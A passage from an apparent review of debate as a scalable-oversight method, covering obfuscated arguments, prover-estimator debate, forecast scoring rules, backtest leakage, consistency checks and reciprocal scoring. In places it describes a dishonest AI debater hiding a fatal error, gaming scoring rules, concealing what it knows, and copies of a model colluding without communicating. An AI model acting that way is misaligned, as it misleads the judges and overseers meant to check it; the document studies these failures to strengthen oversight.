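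Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such overlap. AI agents may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rewarded them. Human reviewers have common blind spots, and research projects use the same methods and assumptions. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the overlap. For example, three results might each depend on two of three assumptions in such a way that any two look unrelated, but the third adds nothing once the judge knows the other two. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so debaters can't check every group in a large body of research.

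Debaters can make an explicit claim about the overlap. Alice might say that the second report doubles the odds left by the first, to 8 to 1, or 89%. Bob can dispute the doubling, and the judge can hear how the researchers worked and what they assumed. This is better than ignoring the problem, but the final claim is still a judgment about how much one report adds to another. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in 2018, in which one debater summarises all the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They thought it would work perfectly if the evidence combined by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

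Using less evidence also helps, since two reports can overlap in only one way. But if an AI agent chooses the two reports, the judge has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases, some of whom draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. They conclude that existing debate protocols can't deal satisfactorily with correlated, uncertain evidence.

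### Errors that neither debater can find

So far, Bob has been able to find any error Alice made. The original theory allows this by giving him unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, he needs to know the true count in each half, and for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ the best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. This is often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may be able to reach an answer by a short route even when the version that people could judge is far too long to produce. Debaters would then have to explore the long version by zooming in on parts of it, without writing it all down.

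In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from factoring. Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number *x* is prime. It is in fact the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that *x* isn't prime, because a fast test shows this without revealing the factors, but Alice says that it is. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of *x*, into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true.

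Bob has to name the false claim, but finding it means finding a factor, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this being too hard for any computer. He can only guess, with a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right interval. Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,000. Alice probably wins, even though both debaters know she is wrong and neither knows where her error is.

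The same thing could happen with expert judgment. Alice might support her forecast of a country's economy in thirty years with forty claims about trade, wages, schools and migration. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is absurd, for example because it implies a growth rate no country has ever sustained, but be unable to say which claim is mistaken. Zoom-in requires him to choose one, and the judge will probably find that claim reasonable.

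### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
3. Alice chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

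Alice gains when she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains more for larger errors. At intermediate steps, Bob's new probabilities replace the human judgment, so she can also gain if they are inconsistent with his earlier ones.

In the factoring debate, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 90% and Alice's conclusion a probability of 0. Alice has to pick a claim whose probability he has wrong. The one she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by 10 percentage points, and if she divides it into ten again, by about 1 point in the next round. She gains almost nothing because she can't find the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably improve on, without using vastly more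 computation than she does if the number of sub-claims, *q*, is small. The computation he needs grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is already about a billion with ten sub-claims.

Bob could use the same doubts against a true argument. If Alice's conclusion needs ten sub-claims to hold and all ten do, he can still say that one of them is probably false, and she may gain too little on any one of them to make up for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable decomposition. Suppose that each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of having a different answer from the true one. The decomposition is ρ-stable if

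*P*(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε. A small ρ means that modest doubts about the parts can cause only modest doubt about the whole.

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support it. Fifteen of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. If every link in a chain has to hold, ρ is the number of links. The five-step forecast therefore has ρ = 5, and a 10% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the whole.

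The definition covers every possible correlation between the errors, which partly answers Bowkis and colleagues. Suppose each of the 60 studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 15 or more are wrong is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose instead there is a 40% chance that the studies share a hidden flaw that makes a random 15 of them wrong. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance that the majority disappears is now 40%. When ρ = 4, no correlation can raise it further. To keep the doubt about the conclusion below 4%, the debaters would have to be 99% sure of each study.

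If the best decomposition is unstable, Alice loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the method less useful but not less safe, since Bob can still beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. They also think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That is sensible, but some true conclusions can be supported only by such arguments, possibly including conclusions about a long chain of conditional events.

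The guarantee for an honest Alice also assumes that she can answer every sub-question correctly, and the last round treats the human judgment as the truth. Her guaranteed reward can also be small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of sub-claims, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002. In July 2026, a new version of the paper corrected the theorem's definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each sub-claim. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error.

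### Two theorems from 2026

Li and colleagues simplify the method. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

In the drug example, if Alice is wrong about the majority, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a study she wrongly counted, even if he picks at random. If she had claimed 50 studies out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject an argument like that.

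When the argument has *d* levels and a sensitivity of at most ρ at each, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything could mean judging 99³, or nearly a million, final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do fundamentally better.

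The theorem assumes that the judge's answer to the final claim is correct by definition. Alice wins a run if her answer matches the judge's and loses otherwise. Repeating the debate makes this assumption more important. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of final claims, and one lost run is enough to reject Alice's answer. An honest Alice then has about a 15% chance (0.99¹⁹⁰) of winning all 190 runs. The judge could allow her a few losses, but a false claim might lose only one or two more runs per hundred than a true one, so it would take several hundred runs to tell them apart.

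Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every small operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads its number, its result and its two inputs. If the computation has *s* operations, the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3

binary digits, which is about 23 for a million operations. The paper proves that a judge who reads an amount proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything that efficient debate can decide at all.

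The judge's final decision may be as simple as checking that "1 and 0" gives 0. The theorem assumes that the judge always gets this right and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values among their open problems, and they also leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters' computing power were limited. The result is encouraging about how much a judge has to read, but narrowing a dispute to one experiment won't help a judge who can't decide how much that experiment matters.

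### Do the parts have to be easy?

Defenders of debate can reply that the final claim doesn't have to be certain. A person who finds it hard to judge a whole research project may be much better at judging one experiment. Bowkis and colleagues agree that decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

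Whether splitting an argument into steps helps a judge depends on how many steps the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time about a whole argument and 90% of the time about each of its five steps. If the judge has to get all five right and the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so splitting up the argument gains nothing. In a debate, the judge may have to decide only the step that Bob disputes, and will be right about it 90% of the time. Narrowing the dispute therefore helps most when one step is seriously wrong and Bob can find it, and much less when small errors run through all five.

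An average of 90% may also be misleading, because a dishonest Alice will put her error where the judge is least likely to notice it. If the judge is right 97.5% of the time about four of the steps and 60% about the fifth, the average is still 90%, but Alice can put her error in the fifth step, and the judge then does no better than before. So it matters that Bowkis and colleagues ask for every part to be easier.

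The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence about this. On code and visual puzzles, for example, pointing out a flaw helped, but arguing about it further did not. None of the results shows that people judge the parts of a forecast or a research conclusion better than the whole. Barnes and Christiano's experience with human debaters suggests that a skilful opponent can sometimes choose parts that are harder to judge.

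For their tests with experts and novices, Bowkis and colleagues propose choosing tasks whose evidence overlaps in complicated ways. They also suggest having AI agents predict sets of correlated events, which would show whether the agents can combine uncertain parts correctly. Researchers could test the defenders' reply directly by having one group of novices judge whole studies and another judge the separate steps, then comparing both groups' verdicts with the experts'. The most important measure would be the novices' accuracy on the step that a dishonest debater would choose.

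## Forecasts that will later be resolved

If Alice and Bob debate in January whether a bill will pass by June, nobody can check the answer at the time, but it will be known by July. A researcher could hold hundreds of such debates, record the judge's conclusion in each, and score those conclusions as the questions "resolve", forecasters' term for when events settle the answer.

Debates about forecasts avoid a weakness of experiments with a hidden answer key, in which the debaters can often show the judge the evidence that settled the question. While a bill is still pending, for example, no evidence settles whether it will pass. The debaters have to argue from indirect evidence, much as they would on a question that nobody will ever resolve, but the researcher can check the judge's answer once the outcome is known.

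Judge accuracy is a poor measure for forecasts because the debaters don't know the answer either. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing, a judge who weighs everything perfectly will say it will pass, and will be wrong 30% of the time. It is better to ask the judge for a probability and score that.

### Scoring a probability

For a single forecast, the Brier score that Rahman and colleagues used is

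(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A judge who gives the bill a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails.

If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show in a short proof. The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The other term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so judges get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

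Other reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the score were the plain distance between *p* and *x*, with lower scores being better, a judge who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Accuracy isn't proper either, since it gives the same credit for 0.51 as for 0.99.

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without knowing anything about the subject. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will be the next pope. Someone who knows nothing about the cardinals can give each one a 1% chance and score 0.0099, which looks excellent. Someone who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual winner, and the others 0.5% each has made a much more useful forecast but improves the score only to 0.0085. For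 this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares AI models' scores with the scores they would get by always giving the base rate, the frequency with which such events happen. In an experiment on debate, the natural comparison is with the same judge's score on the same questions before the debate.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose Alice gives the bill a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.6, and that Alice is exactly right.

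| Outcome | Chance | Alice's score | Bob's score | Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| The bill fails | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

Alice's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. But her lead on any one question is either 0.07 or −0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so luck affects the result far more than skill does. Bob gets the better score 30% of the time, even though his forecast is worse and his arguments may be too.

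Averaging over *n* independent questions of this kind divides the standard deviation by √*n*. The average lead of 0.01 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

*n* = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

Even then, Alice's measured lead would exceed the threshold only about half the time. Over 50 questions, she would still have about a 22% chance of finishing behind Bob.

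More generally, if one forecaster's probability *q* is right and the other's is off by *d*, the number of questions needed is about 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number. When Alice and Bob multiplied five steps and arrived at 0.59 and 0.33, about 57 questions with the same gap would have been enough to settle their disagreement if Alice was right. For a different test, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that researchers need about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI system beats the market's Brier score by 0.02.

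By the same arithmetic, if debate moved the judge from 0.6 to 0.7 on questions like these, a researcher would need about 340 of them to detect the benefit. Most of the debate experiments described earlier used a few hundred questions or fewer, and those questions had definite answers that the debaters could know.

### Outcomes as a reward

The simplest way to train debaters on outcomes instead of the judge's verdicts is to assign a debater to argue, for example, that a bill will pass, and reward the debater if it does. The debater can't learn anything about arguing from this reward, because it doesn't depend on anything the debater says.

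Another scheme has both debaters state a probability and pays Alice

(*p*ᴮ − *x*)² − (*p*ᴬ − *x*)²

where *p*ᴬ is her probability and *p*ᴮ is Bob's. Bob receives the negative of this, so the game is still zero-sum. Alice can't change the first term, and the second is her own Brier score, so her best strategy is to state her real probability.

It matters that the reward depends on how much better one forecast is, because if the developer only rewarded whichever debater came closer, Alice would do as well against Bob's 0.6 by saying 0.99 as by saying 0.7. People respond to incentives like this. Paleka and colleagues report that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

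The better scheme favours good forecasts on average, but each individual reward is mostly noise. In the example, it penalises Alice for the better forecast three times in ten. Training could average out the noise over thousands of questions, if the developer had that many and could wait months for the outcomes.

The scheme also gives the judge no role. Developers want a judge's verdict on questions that will never resolve, so outcomes may be more useful for training an AI judge that then rewards debaters on those questions. This again raises the question of how well results carry over, because a judge trained to assess arguments about next month's votes may be bad at assessing arguments about the next thirty years.

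### Questions with a common cause

The figure of 340 assumes that the questions are independent. Political and economic questions often aren't, because the same election or recession affects many of them. If the questions come in groups of *m*, and Alice's leads within each group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 340 questions count as about 62.

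When many events share a cause, a reckless forecaster can also look like the best one. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who forecasts the events of 2025 before the 2024 American presidential election. Suppose each party has an even chance of winning, and each of many events has a 90% chance of happening if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes a Republican victory and says 90%, for an expected score of 0.09 if the Republicans win and 0.73 if they lose. The gambler does much worse on average, but half the time scores much better than the honest forecaster. A developer who tried many debaters and kept the top scorer would probably keep a lucky gambler. Adding more questions about the same year wouldn't help, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters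 over several separate periods.

### Models that read each other's forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. They used 202 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions had already resolved, but they were published after the models' training data ended.

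Three models first forecast each question separately. Each then read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and could revise its own forecast. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one model. The researchers extracted three pieces of background information for each question from comments on Metaculus. In some groups every model received all three pieces, and in others each model received a different one.

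They measured performance by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper score for which lower is better, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

| Group | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
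| Identical models, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Identical models, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, though only one of the two results was statistically significant. Groups of identical models didn't improve, perhaps because they make the same mistakes. The significant result is fragile because the researchers made four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125.

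The added information had no significant effect on the first-round forecasts. Schneider and Schramm had expected models to benefit from pooling what they knew, but if the information wasn't useful, the experiment couldn't test this. They suspect the summaries lost something important.

The models in this study cooperated. Nobody assigned them sides or rewarded them for exposing each other's mistakes, and no weaker judge had to decide which to believe. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an honest debater would beat a misleading one on a forecast. It does give a reason to be careful about having a single model argue both sides, as most debate experiments do, since two copies may overlook the same thing.

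Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came somewhat closer to debate. They compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In one, three copies criticised each other's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds, but there was no separate judge here either. No difference between any two of the five remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

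*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a method similar to zoom-in. A model writes a debate in which two forecasters who disagree get more specific with each exchange. It then lists the factual questions their disagreement depends on. But the same model writes both sides, and its instructions don't mention a judge.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had AI systems argue opposite sides of an unresolved forecast before a weaker judge. Such a study would be slow but not especially difficult. The judge would state a probability before and after each debate, and the researchers would need several hundred questions whose outcomes share few causes. For comparison, they could give other judges a consultancy on the same questions.

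### How well AI systems forecast

Debate is most useful when the debaters know or understand more than the judge. On forecasts, AI systems now have this advantage over most people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above their median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

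The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute itself says its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

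In the first months of 2026, a team of the best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same 99 questions on Metaculus. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some of the best systems combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer, which fits Schneider and Schramm's result. One cup is weak evidence about which entrant is best, because luck often decides a contest of 50 questions.

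These records protect the judge even if the judge can't follow the argument. Software can't verify Alice's claim that the bill will pass, but the judge can look up how well she did on her last 300 forecasts. The judge could even ignore the debate and copy her probability, or copy a market's. A market's probability is hard to improve on. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, none beat the market price it had been given by more than chance could explain, after correction for the number of tests. A debate about a forecast is therefore worth holding only if it gets the judge closer to the truth than these simpler methods do.

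### Testing on events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means giving a model only what people knew at some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. The danger is leakage, in which information from after that date reaches the model.

Leakage would change what an experiment on debate measures. If Alice and Bob remember from their training data that the bill passed, the pending question becomes a hidden question for them, like those about short stories. An AI judge might also remember the outcome, as might a human judge who follows the news.

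Paleka and colleagues found several ways for information to leak:

- The test itself can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025, on questions that have all resolved, can deduce that the answer is no.
- Search engines don't reliably filter by date. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from that January, about a Nobel Prize announced in October.
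- Models may know about events after their official training cutoff. Told that its cutoff was November 2023 and not October, a version of GPT-4o gave the date of a presidential meeting in mid-November, although it could have guessed this from earlier reports.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work because models can't reliably date what they know.

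A faint memory is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If the pull covers a fraction *w* of the distance, the Brier score falls by a fraction

*w*(2 − *w*)

so half a memory brings 75% of the benefit of a complete one. For example, a model that would honestly have given 0.6 to an event that happened would score 0.16. Pulled halfway to 1, it says 0.8 and scores 0.04.

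The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four still did suspiciously better on the older questions, because a model's knowledge of the world goes stale after its cutoff. Better checks test for a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with one that can't have seen the outcomes. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check had flagged as suspicious, so they don't think researchers should give up on backtests.

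Training on past events is harder still because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, each event a model learns about gives it information about others. For example, a model trained on the result of an election can infer who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order fixes this, but then the model is only trained to forecast a short way ahead.

### Which questions resolve

Even without leakage, the questions that resolve in time for a test are a selected sample. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of past questions for training and testing AI forecasters, keeps only those that were open for trading for more than a week, attracted steady trading, and weren't already nearly certain. It also requires enough evidence from before the outcome to support an informed forecast. Each filter makes sense, but the evidence requirement removes the questions on which debaters would have the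 least evidence to quote.

ForecastBench has a similar bias. About half of its 6,402 questions come from a single database of armed conflicts, according to a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce from the benchmark's 2024 paper. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are disproportionately those with the shortest horizons.

Policy disputes usually depend on conditional questions, such as how much wages would change if a country adopted a new immigration policy. If the country doesn't adopt it, the forecast never resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer systems are probably better, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

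Long-range questions are just as hard to test. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system gave a 7% probability, with reasons a debater could easily attack or defend. One difficulty it listed was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even in 2040 it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

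## Distant consequences and scoring without an outcome

Alice and Bob can debate whether an immigration policy will leave residents better off in thirty years, but the outcome will come too late to be used to reward them. Even then, it won't show how residents would have fared without the policy.

Splitting the question into two ordinary forecasts, one of how residents will fare if the policy passes and one of how they will fare if it fails, can give a misleading estimate of the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A government is most likely to impose a mask mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths in a year with a mandate while believing that the mandate itself would save lives. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed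 the same. This is the question a policymaker cares about, but its answer can't be observed.

Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasts like these, all of which compare a forecast with others from the same forecaster or from other people.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Someone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this example to show how we can find mistakes without knowing any outcomes. If the two forecasts break the rule, at least one is wrong, although we can't tell which.

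A consistency check takes a question, adds related questions whose answers must obey some rule of probability, and puts each one to the forecaster separately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such rules, including these:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| *P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1 | The chances that wages rise and that they don't must add up to 100% |
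| *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*) if *A* implies *B* | Wages can't be more likely to rise by 10% than to rise at all |
| *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) | The steps of a forecast must multiply to give the whole |

They measure a violation by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if that party wins. A trader can sell the forecaster one ticket for each party, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than a dollar. The measure they use is a refinement of this idea. If the forecaster gives a probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the violation is

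−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

which is 0 when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the level at which a forecaster fails the check. For 0.01 and 0.89, which also miss the correct total by 0.1, it is nearly six times as large, because an error of that size matters more when an event is almost certain or almost impossible.

Among the AI forecasters that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the consistency checks. Researchers could therefore use consistency as an early indication of which forecasters are accurate, and the paper includes 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028. But the questions behind the correlation all resolved within a few months in 2024, so it is only a hypothesis that the same holds over longer periods.

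Consistency also seems to be a poor target. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found that prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced serious violations of the first rule from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but the model became slightly more likely to give different answers to the same question when it was reworded.

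Training for consistency has worked better on some short tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained a model to give answers that predict one another and don't conflict. The model did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. The institute adds that nobody knows whether consistency over any fixed-size set of questions is enough to make a model consistent overall. On large problems, the model would have to work out for itself which questions bear on each other.

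In a debate, Bob can use these rules to cross-examine Alice. If she says the policy has a 70% chance of raising wages by 10% and later says it has a 60% chance of raising them at all, he can show the judge both figures. The judge can see that they contradict each other without knowing any economics or waiting thirty years, and a developer could reduce Alice's reward for each contradiction.

The judge could not use the penalty to decide which of two consistent debaters is right. When Alice and Bob multiplied the probabilities of five steps to forecast whether a bill would become law, they got 0.59 and 0.33, and neither broke a rule. Two debaters who start from the same false theory of how economies grow can still pass every check. A dishonest debater could also invent a complete future with no contradictions and answer every question as if it were certain to happen, and those answers would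 be consistent.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecaster with other people instead. In the method that Karger and colleagues propose:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the answer to a question that may never resolve.
3. The organisers pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the median forecast of the other group.

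Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on when they want to match each other but can't talk. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with one another could also agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, each of whom earns a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling whatever the others do, and expects careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

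Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. If *t* is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and *m* is their best guess at the other forecasts, the forecast that suits them best is

(α*t* + π*m*) / (α + π)

where α is how much they care about being right and π is the size of the prize. When everyone has unbiased information, *t* and *m* are the same, so the forecaster reports honestly. But training on this reward alone would give a debater no reason to care about *t* except as a clue to *m*. In effect α would be 0, and the only thing left to learn would be what the other group is going to say.

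This is a problem for anyone who knows more than the group. Suppose that Bob finds an obscure study that lowers his estimate from 0.6 to 0.3. He thinks the other group has a 10% chance of finding it too and will otherwise say 0.6. His best report is then

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57

so the reward makes him conceal most of what he learned. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups whose members share information. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with a study that anyone might come across, but not with an argument that only the most capable debater would think of, and developers want debate mainly for arguments like that.

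Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. The researchers offered prizes to some of them for being close to the outcome and to others for being close to a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The researchers measured error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better:

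| Incentive | Median error of the central forecast |
|---|---|
| None | −0.34 |
| Match the outcome | −0.53 |
| Match the superforecasters | −0.52 |

The two groups with an incentive did about equally well, though the group predicting the outcome did slightly better when the researchers scored the full range of each forecast (*p* = 0.03). The study shows that people will work about as hard to predict an expert panel as to predict an event. It doesn't show what happens when nobody can check the outcomes, because the panel's prizes depended on them, and no organiser could pay a panel that way for a forecast about 2060.

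A second study came closer to this situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. Each person's bonus depended only on the other team's forecasts. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Some later research supported their forecasts, finding for example that bans on large gatherings had little effect. The forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy. Other research found weaker evidence for these orders, though the orders studied were often less strict than the one the forecasters considered.

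The forecasters also estimated total deaths, which people could later check. Their median for 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, which was still within the range they had considered plausible. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The bonus didn't penalize these errors, because it depended on matching the other team's estimates.

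A developer could score debaters without an outcome by rewarding Alice when her probability is close to a panel's. If the panel hasn't heard the debate, she will do best by repeating conventional opinion. If it has, she can share what she knows, but she can also increase her reward by misleading the panel towards her own number. The developer could instead reward the judge for predicting the verdict of a second judge, who reads a separate debate on the same question. A misleading argument that appeared in only one debate would then be less useful to the first judge. But if the same model argued in both debates, the same argument would probably appear in both.

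AI forecasters also make collusion easier. Karger and colleagues worry that friends on opposing teams could agree on an answer and skip the work, so they recommend keeping the teams anonymous. Two copies of an AI model don't need to communicate to do this, because each can often predict the other's answer from its own.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of people they think will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The information score for answer *k* is

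ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*)

where *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who gave the answer and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will answer yes, and 30% do. Each person who said yes earns ln(0.3/0.2) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Each person who said no earns ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, even though most people gave that answer.

A second score rewards good predictions:

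Σ *x̄ₖ* ln(*yₖ* / *x̄ₖ*)

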